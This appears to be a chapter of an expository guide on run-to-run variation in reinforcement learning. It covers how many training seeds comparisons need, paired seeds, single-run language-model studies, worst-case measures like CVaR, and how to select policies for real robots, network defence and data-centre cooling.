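Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean to compare methods, and its resistance to odd results helps with that. They also propose an optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, which does count failures. With a target of 800, the gap would be 30% of the target for the method that fails three times in ten. Still, finding out how often training fails on a particular task requires many runs of that task.

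### Three runs that happen to agree

Fast simulators make many training runs practical for some tasks. *CRAX* trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight simulated safety tasks and tracked how the 95% confidence interval narrowed with more runs. Across tasks, the interval's half-width (the distance from the average to either end) was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that.

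Much of the early gain from adding runs probably comes from the way confidence intervals account for uncertainty about the spread between runs. The usual formula for a 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for twenty. Past five runs the multiplier changes much less, and the interval narrows roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

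The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten runs, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest navigation tasks but about 30% on three others, in which a robot pushes a block, walks with some feet off the ground or steps around hazards. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 runs, because an agent occasionally learned nothing useful. Five runs may therefore be enough for some tasks in a benchmark but far too few for others.

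In the two tasks where the first three runs gave a narrower interval than all 20, Reacher Reach (a robot arm reaching for a target) and Point Push (the block-pushing task), those three runs happened to have similar scores. If scores are normally distributed, the measured standard deviation has a 22% chance of being less than half the true value with three runs, 9% with five, and about 1% with ten. Rare failures make such underestimates more likely. An experimenter who stops at three runs because the results look consistent is most likely to stop when those runs understate the true variation.

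### How many runs a comparison needs

Power analysis estimates the number of runs before an experiment begins. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For two methods with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, the number of runs each needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference worth detecting. The constants $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on how many false alarms and missed differences the experimenter will accept. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. The formula then gives 4 runs per method if the methods differ by two standard deviations, 16 if they differ by one, and 63 if they differ by half of one. With so few runs as 4, the formula is slightly optimistic.

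Colas and colleagues compared two kinds of exploratory noise for DDPG on HalfCheetah. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant under Welch's test ($p = 0.1$). If the true difference were the 1,382 points observed, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs of each and 19% with ten. They then trained ten agents with each kind of noise and found a significant difference ($p = 0.0037$).

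The 51% and 19% are for a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction, chosen beforehand. By the same calculation, a two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% and 31% of the time.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach statistical significance. With five runs of each method and this much spread, a gap must be at least about 1,400 points to pass even the one-sided test. If the true advantage were 700 points, the measured gap in nearly every significant result would be at least twice as large. This is selection bias, which also inflates tuning scores.

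Calculating how many runs an experiment needs requires an estimate of the spread between runs, and a small pilot study often underestimates it. Colas and colleagues give an example with a true standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 0.9 between methods. The experiment needs 17 runs per method, but if the estimate from a pilot of five runs happens to be 0.6, the formula gives only seven. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is more than most studies train in total, and adding some runs to the number the formula gives.

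Testing each agent more can't make up for training too few agents. In the grid-world comparison of LSTM and MLP agents, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a 5-point difference in success rate would take 43 seeds with one round of tests per agent and 36 with three further rounds. Three seeds would have been enough to detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. The actual gap was 25 points, so a three-seed pilot would have been adequate by luck. On the yes-or-no measure of whether an agent "acquired" the task, detecting a 10-point difference would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference 369.

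### Sharing seeds between methods

An experimenter can sometimes gain precision without more runs by training both methods on the same seeds and averaging the difference within each pair. If both methods have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their scores on the same seed have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

When the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, pairing gives the same precision as twice as many unpaired runs, and when $\rho = 0.9$, the same as ten times as many. Pairing gains nothing when $\rho = 0$ and makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is negative.

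*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compares a simulated economy of 100 households with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. A learning algorithm set the government's taxes. Across seeds, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for total output and wealth inequality. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for this change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the interval that ignored the pairing ran from −0.097 to 0.018 and so included zero.

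Sharma suggests that the seed largely decides which of a few tax regimes the learner settles into, and that the basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. There is less reason to expect this pattern in many deep reinforcement-learning tasks. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between agents that shared their initial weights and early actions, and rounding errors alone made Nagarajan and colleagues' agents diverge. Once two algorithms choose different actions, the same random numbers apply to different situations.

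Pairing should help most when the seed fixes something that makes the task easier or harder for both methods. In the cyber-defence experiments, for instance, each run trained on a newly drawn computer network. Training both methods on the same networks would cancel out the differences in difficulty.

If the correlation is near zero and there are few runs, the paired interval is typically wider than the unpaired one, because $n$ differences give a poorer estimate of the spread than $2n$ separate scores. It is about 20% wider with five seeds and about 55% wider with three.

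Whether pairing runs by seed helps can depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model on mathematics. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. Cue-GRPO is a variant that changes how much credit correct answers receive. Each method had one run on each of the same three seeds. The table gives the percentage of competition problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

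| Seed | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, Cue-GRPO | 256 attempts, GRPO | 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

With 256 attempts, the two methods' results are strongly correlated across the three seeds (0.97). The 95% interval for Cue-GRPO's advantage is 0.8 to 6.0 points with pairing and −3.0 to 9.7 without it. With one attempt, the best seed for one method was the worst for the other, the correlation is close to −1, and pairing doubles the width of the interval. Correlations from three pairs are very uncertain, so it is sensible to decide whether to pair before seeing the results.

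Three pairs are also too few for some tests to give $p < 0.05$. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, uses a permutation test that measures how often randomly flipping the signs of the differences gives a total as large as the real one. Even if all three pairs favour the same method, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

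### Training that is too costly to repeat

Many language-model studies have fewer than three runs. Training a large model once can use most of a project's budget, so researchers often train each configuration a single time. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, reports no error bars. In the paper's checklist, the researchers explain that they lacked the computing power and money for several seeds, and they note that influential earlier work used a similar protocol.

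Several 2026 papers trained each configuration three times, which gives some idea of the risk. *Correctness vs Efficiency* trains models to write code, and *MLToolBench* trains agents to use software tools in machine-learning projects. *TeamGym* trains a model on team decisions, including finance questions. *The Illusion of Diversity* compares GRPO with a variant on mathematics problems.

The last column of the table uses a rule from *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studied speech models, not reinforcement learning. The difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so it will be larger than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time. A smaller gap between two methods could easily be due to the seed.

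| Study | Model size (weights) | Standard deviation between runs | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 0.2 to 0.5 points | 0.6 to 1.4 points |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, GRPO | 7 billion | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| *MLToolBench*, reward for outcome only | 35 billion | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| *TeamGym*, finance questions | 7 billion | 8.8 points | 24 points |

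The spread is small in three of the four, probably because every run starts from the same trained model. The seeds in *MLToolBench*, for example, changed only the order of the tasks and the sampling of the model's attempts. Its new training method beat the simpler one by about 21 points on familiar kinds of task, so one run of each would have been enough to detect the gain. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, an estimate of 1.0 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 6.3.

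The *TeamGym* runs improved on the original model by 15.6, 24.0 and 6.4 points. The 95% intervals, computed by resampling the test questions, excluded zero for two of the runs but not for the third. A researcher who trained only once could have reported a large gain or no clear gain, depending on the seed. Part of the variation may come from a small test set, since each interval is more than 20 points wide.

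Intervals of this kind account for variation from the choice of questions but not from the choice of seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and measured "behavioural dependence", a test of whether the model's reasoning is faithful. The three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but the second had the opposite sign to the other two.

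Runs that share a starting point can also fail outright. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights trained on Countdown, a number puzzle. Plain GRPO ended at 7.7% accuracy on two of four seeds and at 43% to 47% on the other two, so no run ended near its average of 26.4%. A version that adjusted the difficulty of the puzzles during training never fell below 25.1%. That result is encouraging, but if the two methods were equally prone to collapse, both collapses would still occur with plain GRPO about one time in five.

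A single run can support a claim about a very large effect. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), training a language model to score well on a teaching measure made its tutoring collapse. The paper reports one run per configuration and notes that small differences between configurations can't be distinguished from chance. But the collapse affected every test case in every configuration, including 200 cases outside the training data, which would be very hard to explain by one unlucky seed. The configurations also provide a kind of replication, since each was trained separately.

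Some properties of a trained model vary much less between runs than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same supervised fine-tuning on a model with 35 billion weights. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tried, but the model reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, in all three runs. A single run would have been enough to check the language of the reasoning, but misleading about accuracy.

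*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes measurements that one run can bound from claims about training. An experimenter can bound the speed of a finished model from one run by measuring it on many prompts and under several settings. But a single run cannot establish that a new training method improves accuracy by 2 points, or that a method is stable, since stability is a comparison between runs.

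Verma measured a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With that spread, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Verma applied this standard to the project's earlier claims and retracted the claim that a model stored at low precision performed as well as the full-precision version, because it rested on one seed. Reducing the spread between runs can take less compute than adding runs. The low-precision model's standard deviation was about a third as large, which cut the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to six or seven.

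Researchers who cannot repeat every configuration can repeat one and use its spread to judge the rest. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends doing this before comparing variants, since even one extra run can show that the differences are noise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses five fine-tuning runs of one setting, again without reinforcement learning. The results were close together, and the researchers treat this as support for their single runs in other settings, while noting that they did not repeat those.

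The spread between seeds can differ from one setting to another. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* estimated that detecting one difference between groups of speakers would take five seeds with 460 hours of training data but one seed with 960 hours. For another measure, it estimated 94 seeds, which it describes as more than anyone will train. Because it estimated each spread from six runs, the paper presents these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

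## Judging a policy that will be deployed

A researcher comparing algorithms wants to know how well a training method usually performs. Someone deploying a policy to control a robot or a cooling plant needs to know how that particular policy will perform, and perhaps how its replacement will perform after retraining. These questions need different evidence, and a single benchmark score doesn't distinguish between them.

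| Question | Evidence that answers it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the training method on average? | The average score over many runs | How good any one policy is |
| How good is this policy? | Many fresh episodes with this policy, with training switched off | What retraining would produce |
| How good will the next retrained policy be? | The full range of scores over many runs, including the worst | Where in that range the next policy will fall |

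Suppose a method's policies average 500 points, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs and 30 between episodes. An engineer trains ten policies, tests each on five episodes and keeps the one with the highest score, which will be about 537 on average. Selection bias inflates that score. With no further training, the chosen policy will score about 526 on 1,000 fresh episodes. A new policy trained with the same settings will score 500 on average.

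Picking the best of ten training runs is therefore sound if the engineer freezes the winner and retests it. If the system will be retrained, picking the best of ten is misleading unless each retraining repeats the whole procedure. When 30% of runs fail, as 30% of PPO's did on the pendulum, all ten fail only about six times in a million. An operator who plans to train ten policies every time should test the whole procedure by repeating it and scoring each winner on fresh episodes.

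The best run can be far better than a typical one. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained PPO agents to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes for each finished policy. On a network of 50 computers where attacker and defender moved in random order, agents with one reward function let the attacker control an average of 27.0 computers. The best of the 25 runs allowed 0.94. An operator who deployed that policy unchanged would have a nearly secure network, while one who retrained it once could expect the attacker to control about half the computers. With a slightly different reward function, the average was 18.0 and the best run again 0.94, so the difference between the reward functions would not show up in a comparison of best runs.

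In *A View on Deep Reinforcement Learning in System Optimization*, Haj-Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) reviewed work on tasks such as scheduling jobs in data centres. They wrote that retraining often fails to give the same results, and blamed the large state and action spaces of these problems, which take many samples to learn. This was their reading of the field, and they did not measure how the spread of results changed with the size of these spaces.

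### One policy, many scores

Even a frozen policy can score differently from one play of a game to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, a 2019 study of Atari agents, Kaleigh Clary and three co-authors trained three algorithms on five games with ten seeds each, then had each finished policy play its game 100 times. The game software did not repeat actions at random, as some versions do, so much of the variation in scores probably came from the policies, which choose their actions partly by chance.

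The score distributions differed in shape from case to case. For one combination of algorithm and game, all ten policies had similar distributions, so a researcher who played only a few games with each would have mistaken luck in single games for differences between seeds. PPO's scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. Their average was 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but if that standard error was computed from all 1,000 games, the scores of single games had a standard deviation of about 100 points.

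Two other games had score distributions with two peaks, for different reasons. On Space Invaders, the peaks appeared when the researchers pooled scores from different policies, so choosing the right policy could avoid the lower peak. On Q\*bert, individual policies trained with an algorithm called A2C had two peaks, so a deployed policy would sometimes play well and sometimes badly. The average score on Q\*bert was 2,425, one of the scores the agents obtained least often.

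Clary and colleagues also warn against choosing a policy by its highest score, because that favours policies with erratic results. They recommend playing many games with each candidate, reporting the whole distribution of scores, and correcting for the selection by resampling the winner's scores or using separate sets of games. These steps take far less computation than training more agents.

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) proposes measuring how consistently a single policy performs, separately from its average performance, so that users can decide how much average performance to give up for consistency.

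### Measuring the worst cases

A user who cares about bad outcomes can measure them in several ways. A low percentile, such as the 5th, is the score that all but the worst 5% of outcomes reach. The probability of falling below a required score is useful when the task sets a clear minimum. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. For $n$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, and a chosen share $\alpha$, it is approximately

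$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n$$

Chan and colleagues used CVaR to measure worst outcomes. It describes the risk in retraining when computed across runs, and the risk in using a fixed policy when computed across tests of that policy. On Atari games, they found that Rainbow had a clearly higher median score than IQN, another descendant of DQN, but that IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

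The following example compares two training methods with 100 runs each, for a task that requires a score of at least 600.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 100 runs | 92 score 900, 8 score 0 | Spread evenly from 700 to 800 |
| Average | 828 | 750 |
| 10th percentile | 900 | 710 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 180 | 705 |
| Runs below 600 | 8% | 0% |

Method A has the higher average, and because fewer than one in ten of its runs fail, it also has the higher 10th percentile. Its failures show up in CVaR and in the share of runs below 600. If a system retrains its controller every night and deploys it the next morning without a test, Method B is the better choice, because Method A has a 92% chance of producing at least one failed controller in 30 nights. If an engineer trains one policy and tests it before use, Method A is better, because a few episodes would expose a policy that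 scores zero and the engineer could train another.

Real results can follow the same pattern as Method A's. In the study by Bates and colleagues, 23 of the 25 runs with one reward function found a policy that kept the attacker out entirely on the network of 50 computers when the defender always moved first. The average across all 25 runs was still 1.36 compromised computers, so the other two must have averaged about 17.

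In their other simulator, MiniCAGE, which models a company network of 13 computers, the agents with the better average did worse in the worst cases. Agents rewarded only when the attacker was contained averaged 1.29 compromised computers, against 1.41 for agents with the simulator's standard reward. In the worst 5% of tests, they averaged 3.11, against 2.02 with the standard reward. Agents with the simpler reward also let the attacker disrupt the most important server more often (0.28 times per episode against 0.03), but they let the attacker gain high-level access to machines less often (22 times per episode against 34), and mostly on ordinary users' computers. Which agent is riskier depends on how much harm an attack on each machine would do. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards generally give lower-risk policies, and the results from their first simulator support this, but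 an operator who cared most about the worst 5% of cases in MiniCAGE would choose the standard reward.

These measures need more data than an average does. The worst 5% of 25 runs is about one run. Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur less than 1% of the time takes 299 outcomes without a failure. In a simulator, 299 episodes of a frozen policy are often quick to run, but few projects can complete 299 training runs. It is therefore much easier to show that failures are rare for a policy that has already been trained than for the policy that another training run would produce.

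### What published security studies report

McFadden and colleagues, who lengthened a web-security agent's observation in the earlier experiment, also examined how researchers evaluate deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. They searched three databases, found 1,603 papers and kept the 363 that had appeared in highly ranked venues or averaged more than ten citations a year. Of these, 66 were in English, ran to more than four pages and applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem as their main contribution. The papers date from 2018 to 2025.

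Two reviewers judged each paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of their verdicts. They settled the rest by discussion and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous, so the counts are probably not too harsh. But the sample consists of influential papers, and lesser-known ones may differ.

| | Missing | Partial | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several training runs, with analysis of the variation between them | 38 | 6 | 22 |
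| Hyperparameters | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 19 |

Training once is acceptable if the researchers intend to judge and release one frozen policy. But a paper usually recommends a method, and readers who follow it will train their own agents. Readers of the 38 papers can't tell whether the reported result was typical. The counts also imply that at least 17 papers neither examined the variation nor reported all their hyperparameters, so other researchers couldn't reliably repeat the training.

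To illustrate the risk, McFadden and colleagues trained PPO in MiniCAGE 20 times with each of four configurations: the default, and three that each changed one setting (the learning rate, the discount factor or the limit on policy changes). After 2.5 million steps, the scores differed widely. The default and the version with the altered limit had levelled off, while the other two were still improving and varied more between runs.

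After 500,000 steps, the altered learning rate would have ranked second if judged by the upper end of its 95% interval, although its average ranked lower. If scores are normally distributed, roughly a third of single runs would score above that upper end, so a study with one run could easily report a score that high.

### Tests that differ from training

A policy can score very well on every measure above and still fail if the tests are too unlike the real task. McFadden and colleagues judged that 12 of the 66 papers trained and tested agents in overly simple environments and that another 15 made only some effort at realism.

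Researchers trained two versions of an agent that searches websites for security flaws, one on both easy and hard cases and the other on easy cases alone, with 20 runs each. On easy test cases, the two versions found 88.5% and 88.7% of the flaws, respectively. On hard ones, they found 41.1% and 29.8%. The easy test therefore overstated how well both would do on realistic cases and hid the difference between them. The 95% intervals on the hard cases overlap slightly, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

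Conditions can also change after deployment. In 23 of the 66 papers, the researchers did not account for changes that their task was bound to involve, and in 13 they accounted for only some. Usually they left out changes in the behaviour of other participants, for example by having an attacker always follow the same plan. McFadden and colleagues tested such a change in MiniCAGE, using one attacker that heads straight for the critical server and another that tries to take over the entire network on the way.

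| Attacker during training | Tested on the direct attacker | Tested on the wandering attacker | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Wandering | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

An agent trained on the direct attacker looks excellent against it, at −19.0, but does worst of all against the other attacker. On the mixture, it scores about the same as the agent trained on both, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Their worst results differ more, at −104.1 and −79.2. Averaging over possible conditions can hide a weakness just as averaging over runs can, so it helps to report the score under each condition as well.

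A small change, such as who moves first, can matter as much as a new opponent, and its effect can be hard to predict without testing. Agents trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 under the same rule and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when they moved first instead. Even when the test order was random, agents trained with a random order scored worse (−24.6) than agents that had always trained with the attacker moving first (−18.3).

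An ordinary neural network accepts a fixed number of inputs, so a policy trained to protect 20 computers can't be tested on 50. The operator has to train a new policy for the larger system, and the relevant evidence is a set of training runs at that size.

Results from small systems may not hold on larger ones. With one of the reward functions that Bates and colleagues tested, the average number of compromised computers was 0.92, 0.97, 0.85 and 0.69 on networks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 computers, but 6.58 on a network of 50. Training on the largest network ran for only 25% more steps than on the 20-computer network, so longer training might have reduced the jump. Even so, tests at the four smaller sizes would have given no warning of it. The transformer-based agents described earlier can accept more computers, so the same frozen policy can be tested on a larger network.

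### Choosing a policy for a real machine

It is hard to choose a policy for a real robot from simulation alone. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. Policies from different seeds learned substantially different techniques. Some dropped the peg above the hole and caught it again at a better angle, which worked in simulation but often failed on the real arm because it needed precise timing. Yin and colleagues therefore tested each policy in simulation with random errors added to its actions, and chose the one that succeeded most often. They report that this measure correlated well with success on the real robot, but give no figure.

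For other robots, rankings from simulation have predicted real performance poorly. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, ranked 13 policies saved while training a humanoid robot to walk by how well each performed on the real robot as it stepped in place. They compared this ranking with several predicted rankings, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was negative for the ranking by training reward and below 0.25 for the ranking by tests in a second simulator.

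Khor and Weng did better with a pessimistic estimate. They estimated how low a policy's average reward could fall if the real robot met the same situations as in the simulator but in different proportions, up to a fixed limit on the difference. Like CVaR, this gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The correlation rose to 0.55 with the most favourable limit, but they could find that limit only by comparing the predictions with the real results. With 13 policies, a correlation of 0.55 is only borderline statistically significant. In a second test, with five policies on uneven ground, the simulator's ranking matched the real one perfectly under one scoring rule, but the correlation was −0.3 under another that counted only stability.

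Tests on real hardware are the deciding check on a policy, but they are slow, so researchers run few of them. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a cheap robot arm that learned from recorded demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Four seeds of one model succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. The same saved policy also scored differently when retested, and two sets of ten attempts had to differ by about six successes before chance was an unlikely explanation. A policy that succeeds in nine of ten attempts could have a true success rate as low as about 55%, so it needs fresh attempts before anyone relies on the 90% figure.

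A common compromise is to use simulation to choose which policies to test on the real system. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes choosing the top few policies for a four-legged robot in simulation, then testing those on the real robot and keeping the best.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a different approach, suited to judging a method. For each training method, the researchers ranked 30 seeds by simulated reward and tested the median one on a real robot arm, which reached for 50 target points. The median seed represents a typical run better than the best one does. But their significance test compared scores across the 50 points, so it shows that one policy beat another, not how much real performance would vary if they retrained either method.

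Operators of energy systems often test policies in stages because a bad one could damage equipment or interrupt a service. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for data-centre cooling built around a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with measurements from the real plant. The system stores a range of trained policies, tests them in the twin before use, and has experts check the choice. In case studies on a real cooling system, it used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control without breaking the centre's service commitments. This result supports the whole procedure of training, testing and choosing, but gives little evidence of how a typical single policy would perform.

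*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes a longer path to deployment. After simulation and hardware tests, the policy would run in "shadow mode", where it receives live sensor data and its decisions are logged but not carried out. It would then control a small, non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode can reveal obviously bad decisions, but the existing controller still determines which states occur, so the log can't show where the new policy's own actions would lead. Finding that out requires the limited trial with real control.

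*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a survey in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had reached a real building. It also describes a SAC agent that controlled one building's cooling for two months. In simulation, the agent had matched an idealised planning controller on temperature but used 29% more energy. In the building, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. Because the agent was compared with a different controller in each setting, these results don't show how well the simulation predicted reality. The field test is good evidence about that policy in that building and season, but much weaker evidence about a retrained policy or another building.

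Some robots keep learning after they leave the simulator, so there is no frozen policy to test. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of physical robot, carried out to find which design choices made learning stable. Some widely used default settings were harmful. Because a failed run happens on the robot itself, the user has to know before learning starts how often the training method fails.
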